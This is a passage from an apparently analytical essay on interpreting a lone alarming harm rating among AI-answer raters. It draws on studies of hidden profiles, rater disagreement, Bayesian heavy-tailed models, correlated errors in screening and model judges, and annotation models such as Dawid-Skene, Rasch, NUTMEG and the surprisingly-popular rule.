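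Panel discussion can fail to bring out what only some members have noticed. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the candidate whom the facts favoured. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths and a rival looked better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, although they had all the facts between them.

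Stasser later offered a simple explanation. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*. If *n* members know it, the chance that the group hears it at all is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time, but a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. The discussion therefore consists mostly of what everyone knew beforehand.

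Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. Because the experimenters designed the tasks to make most members start out wrong, we can't infer how often that happens on real panels. Raters who label answers usually work alone, so the finding is more relevant to a release meeting where one specialist knows about a problem and eight colleagues don't.

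### Knowledge that only some raters have

Experts are often more alarmed than ordinary raters. Trust and safety experts at the company behind DICES also judged the 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

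This is decent evidence that a majority of ordinary raters can overlook what a specialist would flag, but weaker evidence that the conversations were dangerous. The same in-house experts write the guidelines for raters, so their labels show what the company's policy counts as unsafe, not whether anyone would have been harmed. The evidence also doesn't support the judgment of a lone alarmed rater who isn't an expert. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters in the same dataset objected whenever the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and in the example they give, the experts had labelled the reply safe.

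Personal experience can matter as much as training. In one DICES conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied "Great!" and promised to wait. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) reports that 61 of 96 raters called this reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. If those rates held in general, a majority of five randomly chosen White raters would call the reply unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for five Black raters. On a small panel, whether an objection comes from one rater or several can depend on whom the developer happened to hire.

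Homan and colleagues also mention coded racist language, which looks harmless to people who have not learned to recognise it. A rater who knows the code may be the only one on a panel to object and still be right. But we can't tell from the figures for the lynching tree how many of the calmer raters missed the reference and how many understood it but thought the chatbot's vague reply acceptable.

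A rater's demographic group is also a poor guide to how that person will judge a particular answer. Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 ratings and estimated, for example, that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were about three times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe. But the plausible range for that estimate was 0.79 to 15.71 times, and the dataset contained only ten Indigenous raters in total.

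### Raters who draw the line elsewhere

Raters in HateXplain, the dataset that Muhumuza and colleagues studied, often agreed that a post was bad but disagreed about how bad it was. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (43%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, and no rater chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people put the boundary in different places.

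That is plausible, but carelessness could produce a similar pattern. "Offensive" lies between "normal" and "hateful", so a rater who is off by one step in either direction will create a dispute over an offensive post. We would expect offensive posts to be the most disputed even if every rater held the same standard. Raters disagreed on 68% of offensive posts, compared with 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones.

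A majority vote removes a rare extreme judgment from the training labels, whatever caused it. A classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on majority labels matched the majority label on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of disputed ones. Its confidence still averaged 71% when it misclassified posts on the border between hate speech and offensive speech. Training on the raters' actual split lowered that confidence to 65% but did not noticeably improve the classifier's accuracy.

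Specialists do not necessarily agree any better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models. The researchers wrote the messages to the models, describing problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After practicing together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

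Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor. The values ranged from 0.087 for how clearly the AI explained its limits to 0.295 for how well it seemed to listen.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about some topics than others. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. Disagreement was very slightly higher for hallucinations than for suicide or self-harm, although Jafari and colleagues say it was highest for those two. The gap between the most and least disputed topics was 0.14 points, which is not large on a five-point scale. Still, seven of the ten most disputed answers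 concerned suicide or self-harm, though only a fifth of all the answers did.

The raters disagreed most about the AI's limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews, C reported giving high marks only if an answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

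Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two held incompatible clinical philosophies, and doubt that more training or adjudication would help. At least part of the gap may have a more ordinary explanation. The written scale describes a 4 as having a "clear role statement" and a 2 as having no disclaimer, and C, who would look like the outlier in an average, seems to have followed it more literally than A. The developer would still have to decide whether it wants the disclaimer, but after that, clearer instructions could probably bring the scores much closer.

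It is unclear which psychiatrist was most worried about harm. The published severity scale runs from 1 (death or irreversible harm is likely) to 5 (no harm is foreseeable). C's average was 4.73, the highest of the three, which on that scale means C saw the least danger, but Jafari and colleagues interpret it as meaning that C saw the most. Anyone using these ratings to identify the most worried psychiatrist would first have to resolve this contradiction.

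The study shows that the disagreement was systematic. Across all the ratings, A scored an answer higher than C 52% of the time and lower only 15% of the time, which is far too lopsided to be random. But a rater can be consistent and still be wrong. No real users received these answers, so nobody can check whether the ones C marked down would have hurt anyone, or whether the missing disclaimers would have mattered. One of the psychiatrists told the interviewers, "There's no blood test for a good response." HateXplain and DICES also lack any record of what happened to people afterwards, so none of the three can be used to establish that the more alarmed rater was right.

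Developers can get part of the missing evidence by mixing known hazardous answers into the raters' ordinary work and recording which raters catch them. In laboratory searches, planting known targets and giving people feedback on their responses also reduces the number of rare targets they miss. However, people improve most on the kinds of target that experimenters plant often, and the benefit seems to carry over poorly to other kinds. Developers also can't plant hazards that nobody has recognised yet.

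## How much should one alarm change the estimated risk?

By planting hazards, a developer can estimate roughly how often raters miss them, but the developer still has to decide what to believe about the answer that received the 10. With Bayes' rule, the developer starts from their prior belief about the answer and updates it by comparing how probable the ratings would be if the answer were harmless with how probable they would be if it were dangerous. A very high rating can change the estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether huge mistakes are more or less common than huge hazards.

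### A rating as severity plus error

Suppose a rating *x* is the answer's true severity θ plus the rater's error *e*:

x = θ + e

Leave the other nine raters out for now, and ignore the fact that the scale stops at 10. From experience with similar answers, the developer expects a severity of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The rater's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. If severity and error are both normally distributed, the best estimate after seeing the rating is

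E[θ | x] = m + (x − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where *m* is the expected severity, τ is the standard deviation of severity and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Since τ and σ are equal in this example, the developer should move exactly halfway from 1.5 to the rating. A rating of 5 gives an estimate of 3.25, and a 10 gives 5.75. The developer believes half of the gap, however large the gap is.

This compromise arises because the normal curve falls so quickly. Thomas and Kwa (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on selecting for high scores on a flawed measure, that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above a normal distribution's mean are also at least five above it. Two fairly large deviations are therefore much more probable than one enormous one. In the example, a severity and an error that are each 4.25 points above their averages are about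 70 million times as probable as a single deviation of 8.5 points. But the resulting estimate, 5.75 with a standard deviation of 0.7, is strange because it practically rules out both a harmless answer with a badly mistaken rating and a catastrophic answer with a correct one.

Heavy tails change this. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped but has heavy tails, because far from the centre its density falls only with the inverse square of the distance. In the next table, a Cauchy distribution with half of its probability within one point of the centre replaces one or both normal distributions.

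| True severity | Rater's error | Estimate after a 5 | Estimate after a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3.25 | 5.75 |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | 3.25 | 5.75 |

When only the error is heavy-tailed, a rating of 10 raises the estimate less than a 5 does. A 5 could plausibly come from a somewhat harmful answer, but a 10 is much easier to explain as a blunder. A still higher rating would return the estimate to almost exactly 1.5. When only severity is heavy-tailed, the developer should estimate a severity close to 10, because this rater never makes mistakes that large and catastrophic answers do occur.

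The last row has the same averages as the first, but after a 10 its probability has two equal peaks, one near 1.5 and one near 10. The answer is probably either harmless or terrible, and the average of 5.75 describes neither possibility. This seems closest to the real situation with a lone 10, and a second look is most useful here because it could show which peak is right.

According to Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, Bruno de Finetti noticed in 1961 that a sufficiently distant observation can lose its influence on an estimated centre. Philip Dawid proved in 1973 under what conditions it loses all influence, and Anthony O'Hagan gave alternative conditions in 1979 that are easier to check. If the roles of the observation and the earlier belief are reversed, the same reasoning makes the observation override the belief.

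Variance determines how much weight a source of information gets when the sources roughly agree, but when they conflict, the weight depends on how fast the tails of each source's distribution fall. O'Hagan later called this property "credence". If a density falls like distance to the power −*c*, its credence is *c*. The Cauchy distribution has a credence of 2, and the normal distribution has infinite credence.

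When independent observations agree, their credences add. If all ten raters have Cauchy errors, the nine low ratings have a combined credence of 18 against 2 for the 10, so the 10 has little influence on the estimate even if severity is also heavy-tailed. If their errors are normal, the estimate stays near the panel's average of 2.3. A heavy-tailed severity therefore helps a lone high rating outweigh the developer's expectations, but not nine independent ratings of the same thing.

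That conclusion depends on the assumption that the nine were measuring the same thing. If the danger lies in a chemical step that none of them recognised, their low scores share one cause, but the model counts them as nine separate errors. The proofs also cover only fairly simple models. O'Hagan and Pericchi concluded in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the theory did not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

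### Picking the most alarming ratings

Developers usually investigate the highest of thousands of ratings, not a random sample, and a related result describes what they should expect to find. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward model scores that are the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of items scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average falls back to the average for all items.

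For harm ratings, the second case means that a reviewer who reads only the most extreme flags might find no more danger than in a random sample. Kwa and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for 16,000 pieces of text from a language model were approximately normally distributed. This is somewhat reassuring about reward models, but it doesn't cover human raters who read the scale upside down.

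It also matters whether the error is independent of an item's true value. In a counterexample discussed with Thomas and Kwa's essay, the error is normally distributed for ordinary items and disappears for items of unusually high or low value. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary items, even though the unusual items are scored without error. Similarly, a panel that judges catastrophic answers perfectly but mild ones erratically could give nearly all of its most extreme ratings to mild answers.

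### One flag and nine silences

Yes-or-no flags make it possible to include the chance that a rater simply doesn't see a hazard. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the same for all ten raters. Assume also that, once we know whether the answer is hazardous, one rater's decision tells us nothing more about another's. The probability that exactly one of ten raters flags a hazardous answer is then

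10 · d · (1 − d)⁹

because any of the ten could be the one who flags it, and the other nine must miss it. For a harmless answer, the probability is 10 · f · (1 − f)⁹. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a lone flag is if the hazard is real than if it is not:

LR = (d / f) × ((1 − d) / (1 − f))⁹

The first factor is the evidence from the one flag, and the second is the evidence from the nine judgments without a flag. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a hazard by this ratio. If one answer in 1,000 is hazardous, the prior odds are 1 to 999.

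Suppose a hazard is hard to see, so each rater detects it only 20% of the time, and raters wrongly flag one harmless answer in 1,000. If one rater flags an answer and nine don't, the flag multiplies the odds of a hazard by 200, and the nine non-flags divide them by about 7. Together they multiply the odds by about 27, which raises the risk from 0.1% to about 2.6%. The alarm is still probably false, but the answer is 26 times as likely to be hazardous as a typical one. Whether that justifies a review depends on the resources a review takes and how bad a missed hazard would be.

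If the false-alarm rate is instead 2%, which would still be respectable for a human rater, the ratio falls to about 1.6 and the risk to 0.16%. A lone flag is then weak evidence of harm, because about 17% of harmless answers would draw exactly one flag from a panel like this, compared with 1% in the previous case.

In the final case, the false-alarm rate is again 0.1%, but the hazard is obvious and each rater has a 90% chance of detecting it. The flag alone now multiplies the odds by 900. But the nine raters who didn't flag the hazard would all miss it only about once in a billion times. The combined likelihood ratio is about one in a million, and the risk after the flag is about one in a billion. The better raters are at seeing a hazard, the more certain the developer can be that a lone flag is wrong.

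Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety when a hazard is hard to see and very strong evidence when it would be obvious. With ten raters and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a lone flag counts most when the detection rate is 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 39. At a detection rate of 50%, the flag and the nine silences almost exactly cancel out. At higher detection rates, the estimated risk after a lone flag is lower than it was before anyone rated the answer, though still higher than if all ten raters had stayed silent.

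### When raters miss the same things

The formula multiplies the evidence from the nine silences as if each were an independent judgment of the answer. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* describes the same multiplication for medical tests and states that it is wrong if the tests depend on one another.

Breast screening gives an idea of how wrong it can be to assume that two reviewers miss things independently. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed up 106,093 mammograms from the Netherlands, each read by two radiologists. One radiologist alone would have found 63.9% of the cancers. If the two had missed cancers independently, together they would have found about 87%, but they found 68.8%. The second radiologist caught only about 14% of the cancers that the first had missed.

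Part of that shortfall is not the readers' fault, because the researchers counted cancers that appeared in the two years after a clear mammogram, and some of these probably weren't visible at the time. When a tumour can't be seen, a second reader's failure to find it adds no evidence that it's absent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule that when two tests tend to give the same result, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first missed.

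Panels of language models have the same weakness, and researchers can measure it more easily because models can judge thousands of items on request. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

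Kohli summarised the loss with a formula from survey sampling. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine models were worth about two. Human panels of ten were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, although Kohli estimated this from pooled labels and took the human majority as the correct answer, so the comparison flatters people somewhat. With the same formula, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which made them worth about 3.5.

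Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure of 3.5 describes only lost precision in an average. Using it in place of ten in the likelihood ratio can give impossible answers for lone flags. A better way is to let the detection rate vary from hazard to hazard, so that nearly everyone sees some hazards and nearly everyone misses others. The last column of the next table does this with a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown probabilities. It keeps the average detection rate the same and sets the correlation between any two raters' detections at 0.21. False alarms remain independent.

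| Average detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio if detections are independent | Ratio if detections are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 27 | 21 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.0000009 | 0.18 |

The ratio for the obvious hazard changes most, rising almost 200,000-fold, because the nine misses can now share a cause. For example, a hazard that people usually see may take an unusual form that most of them miss. A lone flag still lowers the risk in this case, but the answer is no longer practically certain to be safe.

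For the hard-to-see hazard, the ratio falls slightly because the flag multiplies the odds by 59 instead of 200. This outweighs the weaker effect of the nine silences, which now divide the odds by about 3 instead of 7. If nine people missed a real hazard, the tenth would probably have missed it too, so the tenth person's alarm is more likely to be a mistake.

### A rater with different knowledge

That last argument fails if the tenth rater doesn't share the others' blind spot. Suppose each rater has the usual 90% chance of flagging 95% of the hazards, but recognizing the other 5% requires knowledge that only one of the ten has. This specialist flags 90% of those too, while the other nine flag them no more often than they flag harmless answers. Every rater flags 0.1% of harmless answers.

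The average rater in this panel detects 86% of hazards. A developer who measured that figure and assumed the raters were independent would calculate a likelihood ratio of about 0.00002 for a lone flag, but the correct ratio is 4.5. If the developer also knows that the specialist raised the flag, the ratio is about 45 and the risk is about 4.3%. If anyone else raised it, the ratio is about 0.005. The ratio therefore differs about 9,000-fold depending on who raised the flag, even though the count of the ten votes is the same.

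You can't tell from an average correlation which raters share a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether models make independent errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of the test items, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges.

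The Dutch screening programme offers a human parallel. Adding a second radiologist, and following up anything that either flagged, would have found 38 more cancers than one radiologist did. Adding a pair of radiographers, the staff who take the images, would have found 87 more. The radiographers also flagged more women, so the share of referrals that turned out to be cancer fell from 37% to 28%. The extra detections may be due as much to their willingness to flag as to their different training.

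### Raters who see each other's answers

Raters can also lose their independence by copying each other. Suppose one rater passes the answer with the hard-to-see hazard, and eight others see that verdict and repeat it. Their nine passes count as one judgment, which barely lowers the odds. If the tenth rater then flags the answer without seeing the other verdicts, the likelihood ratio is about 160 and the risk is about 14%, compared with 27 and 2.6% if all ten had judged independently.

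The tenth rater can usually see the other verdicts and may decide not to object. The radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' study could find out what the first reader had decided, though they tried not to look before making up their own minds. A separate comparison suggests that knowing the first decision matters. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that when Klompenhouwer and colleagues kept the second reader from knowing the first reader's decision, the programme detected 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% when the second reader knew. False-positive referrals also rose, from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women did not differ between the two arrangements, so the benefit is less clear than the detection rates alone suggest.

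### How much the unknown inputs matter

To use the likelihood ratio, a developer needs the base rate of hazards, the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and some idea of how the raters' judgments depend on one another. For rare hazards, all four are usually guesses. The effect of an error in the base rate is at least easy to predict, because assuming a rate ten times as high makes the estimated risk about ten times as high, as long as that risk remains small.

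Uncertainty about the detection rate tends to make a lone flag more alarming. Suppose half of all hazards are obvious, with a detection rate of 90%, and half are hard to see, with a rate of 20%. Averaging the probability of a lone flag over both kinds of hazard gives a ratio of about 13.5. Practically all of that comes from the hazards that are hard to see, since an obvious one would almost never draw only one flag. Putting the average detection rate of 55% into the formula instead would give a ratio of 0.42, which would wrongly make the lone flag seem mildly reassuring. The correct ratio also depends on how common hard-to-see hazards are, which the developer is least likely to know. If only one hazard in 100 were hard to see, the ratio would be 0.27.

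Uncertainty about false alarms has the opposite effect. If the false-alarm rate for the hard-to-see hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the ratio is about 3, much closer to the careless panel's 1.6 than to the careful panel's 27, because a lone flag is itself a sign that the panel may be careless. The false-alarm rate is a good thing to measure first, since halving it roughly doubles the ratio and there are enough harmless answers to test raters on.

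Dependence between raters is harder to measure. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that medical studies often evaluate each test in isolation, so analysts must either assume the tests are independent or borrow an estimate of their dependence from elsewhere. Records of individual raters have the same limitation unless several people separately judged the same confirmed hazards. Even then, a hazard that every rater missed enters the records only if someone finds it another way, so the measured correlation will probably be too low.

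## Can a rater's past record separate error from insight?

Developers seldom have confirmed answers to check raters against, so they usually have to judge a rater's reliability from the labels alone. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in medical records and shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Its data came from anaesthetists who read the same forms on 45 patients and graded each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale.

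### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true class, such as hazardous or harmless, which nobody observes. Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. With two classes, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate are enough to fill in the table. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model also assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout, and that raters' errors are independent once the true class is fixed.

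If we knew the true classes, we could fill in the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could work out the probable classes with Bayes' rule. Since we know neither, the method alternates between the two:

1. Guess each item's class, usually from the share of raters who chose each label.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater gave each label to items of each class. This gives the error tables and the base rate.
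3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each class for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the formula for step 3. For an item rated by *J* people,

P(class k | labels) = π_k θ_1k θ_2k … θ_Jk / (the same product, summed over all classes)

Here π_k is the base rate of class *k*, and θ_jk is the probability that rater *j* would give the label they actually gave if the true class were *k*. For flags, this is the likelihood ratio from the previous section with separate rates for each rater.

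Suppose the method has settled on these tables for three raters, and one answer in ten is hazardous:

| Rater | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

If A flags an answer and B and C don't, A's flag multiplies the odds of a hazard by 45. The lack of flags from B and C multiplies the odds by only 0.77, because they leave most answers unflagged, whether hazardous or not. The probability of a hazard rises from 10% to 79%, although a majority vote would pass the answer. If B and C flag an answer and A doesn't, the probability falls from 10% to 2.5%. But if one answer in 1,000 were hazardous, A's lone flag would raise the probability to only 3.3%.

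On the ten-rater panel, count any score of 5 or more as a flag. The scores on this one answer can't show which raters are reliable, so how we read the lone 10 depends on their records on other answers. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is hazardous, and the nine other raters each catch 20% of hazards and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless answers. If the tenth rater catches 90% of hazards and also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, the probability that this answer is hazardous is about 11%. If the tenth rater instead wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the probability is 0.24%.

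Small datasets can make the estimates far too confident. Pullin and colleagues note that the alternating method often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A rater with no recorded false alarms would then be treated as infallible, and a single flag from that rater would count as proof of a hazard. Their software avoids this by starting each row of the table as if the rater had already labelled eight items of that class and got 60% of them right.

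### Separating a severe rater from a harmful answer

Many-facet Rasch models are designed for graded scores. They come from educational testing, where a mark depends on the examiner as well as the essay. For harm scores, the model can be written as

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ + α − τ_k

where θ is the answer's harmfulness, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the question asked, α is the rater's severity and τ_k is the threshold for giving score *k*. If one rater's α is a unit higher than another's, the odds of choosing any score over the one just below it are 2.7 times as high. (In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), the sign of α is reversed, so a "severe" rater is one who is slow to call a comment hateful.)

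If the tenth rater gives nearly every answer an 8 or more, the model attributes most of the 10 to the rater's severity, and the answer's estimated harmfulness stays low. If the tenth rater usually scores like everyone else, the 10 has a large residual but still raises the estimate, because for a given set of raters a Rasch estimate depends only on the total score. The panel's total of 23 gives the same estimate as seven 2s and three 3s would. Unlike the median, a Rasch model therefore offers no protection against a wild score from a rater who is usually moderate.

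Winsteps makes surprising ratings easy to find. Its *Table 4 Unexpected Responses* describes a list of them that analysts can sort by the size of the residual, and advises recoding some as missing, which amounts to trimming.

Correcting for raters' severity can change which system looks best. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries that 15 raters made for OpenAI. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The data don't show which ranking is right, and many summaries had only one rater.

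The correction also requires different raters to score some of the same answers. If one group of raters scores only answers that nobody else sees, high scores could come from severe raters or from harmful answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with enough shared answers to link all the raters.

Standard many-facet Rasch models assume that a rater is equally severe on every answer, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. A chemist who is strict only about chemistry would get a moderate overall severity and a series of scores that differ sharply from the model's predictions. The chemist could then be excluded, since some projects exclude raters whose scores fit the model poorly. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) used fit statistics, among other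 checks, to remove raters whose labels seemed poor.

Adding a term for each combination of rater and topic can reveal the chemist's pattern. Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar with nine language models that rated hateful comments about 14 groups of people. Of the 126 terms, one for each model and group, 82 were statistically significant. Such a term would show that the chemist is stricter about chemistry, but not whether the stricter ratings are right.

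### How the best rater can look like the worst

Suppose ten raters see 10,000 answers. All ten flag 100 obvious hazards, and a specialist among them also flags 50 obscure ones that the other nine miss. Nobody flags a harmless answer. The specialist has caught all 150 hazards, and each of the others has caught two-thirds of them.

If the Dawid-Skene method starts from majority votes, it treats the 50 obscure hazards as harmless. Every rater then seems to have a perfect detection rate, and only the specialist seems to have raised false alarms, 50 in total. When the method next recalculates whether those 50 answers are hazardous, it still labels them harmless, because nine raters with apparently perfect detection rates did not flag them. The calculation stops there, leaving the best rater on the panel with the worst record.

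A better starting guess wouldn't solve this, because the correct labels fit the model much worse than the wrong ones. Under the model, raters make errors independently, so they would almost never miss the same 50 hazards together. More labels from the same people would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

High agreement doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet they used the answer options in a disordered way, so "strongly agree" did not reliably mark a higher level than "agree".

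### Allowing groups to have different answers

One approach, *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), treats some disagreement as a real difference between groups of raters rather than as error. It assumes that each group has its own correct label for each item. A rater either gives that label or "spams", which means choosing a label without regard to the correct one, whether from carelessness or malice. The model estimates how often each rater spams and what each group's correct labels are.

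Ivey and colleagues compared NUTMEG with majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods on simulated data, where they knew every rater's true opinion. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average spam rate from 0 to 25%.

As the groups disagreed more, NUTMEG still recovered most of the minority's opinions, while the other methods recovered fewer of them. Its estimates of individual raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct label per item. But NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its minority accuracy fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose to 25%.

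Most of that gap comes from having too little data. With five randomly chosen raters, about a third of items would have no minority rater. In a second simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of raters, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15 labels.

The simulated raters behaved just as the model assumes, so these results are close to a best case. With real ratings, NUTMEG's labels helped a classifier predict how different groups judge politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. A more basic problem for hazards is that NUTMEG estimates a separate correct label for each group, so it can detect that chemists and other raters disagree but can't determine whether the answer is dangerous. It also requires data on which raters are chemists, and a lone specialist provides too few labels to count as a group.

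### Keeping every rater's labels

Developers can also postpone choosing whose judgment counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws juries with that make-up, predicts each juror's rating and reports the median of the juries' average ratings.

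When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicted the same rating for every rater. A developer could use this approach to put more chemists on juries for chemistry questions. But a single alarmed juror would still have little effect on the verdict, and the model can't predict how a chemist would react to a hazard unlike anything in the data.

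More recent work trains models on the disagreement itself. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people and trained language models on five versions of the data. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, 0.158 when they used majority votes, 0.146 when they used one rating chosen per answer and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous answers.

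The unanimous version performed worst, but it also contained far less data because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Comparing majority voting with averaging is more informative. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that much of the benefit came from preserving how strongly people objected, something a majority vote discards. The experiment measured ordinary toxicity, so it doesn't show that either approach would catch a rare hazard.

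*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with several. If 10% of raters prefer answer B, reward models with about 10% of the total weight should prefer it too. This method preserves the split of opinion without recording who held which view, so it can't be used to check a rater's record. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove reward models with extremely unusual preferences with only a limited loss of average accuracy. Removing these models is useful for representing public opinion, but it might also remove one that matched the lone specialist.

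### Asking raters what others will say

A specialist often knows that other people will miss the problem. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this knowledge to find correct minority answers without any past record. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than predicted.

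One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. "No" got more votes than people predicted on average, so the rule selects it. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, since both sides were about equally confident.

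For example, suppose 60% of people would say yes if the correct answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People know these figures but not which answer is correct, so they predict that the share saying yes will fall between the two. If the correct answer is no, only 60% say yes, which is lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split. In other questions, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and people priced works of art.

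The art results are the most relevant to rare hazards. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

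Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule selects the best answer given the available evidence, but the proof assumes a large number of ideally rational people who understand how votes would differ between the possible situations. The rule can't make up for relevant evidence that nobody has. People can also manipulate the result by deliberately underpredicting support for the answer they favour, although a scoring system that rewards honest answers can discourage this.

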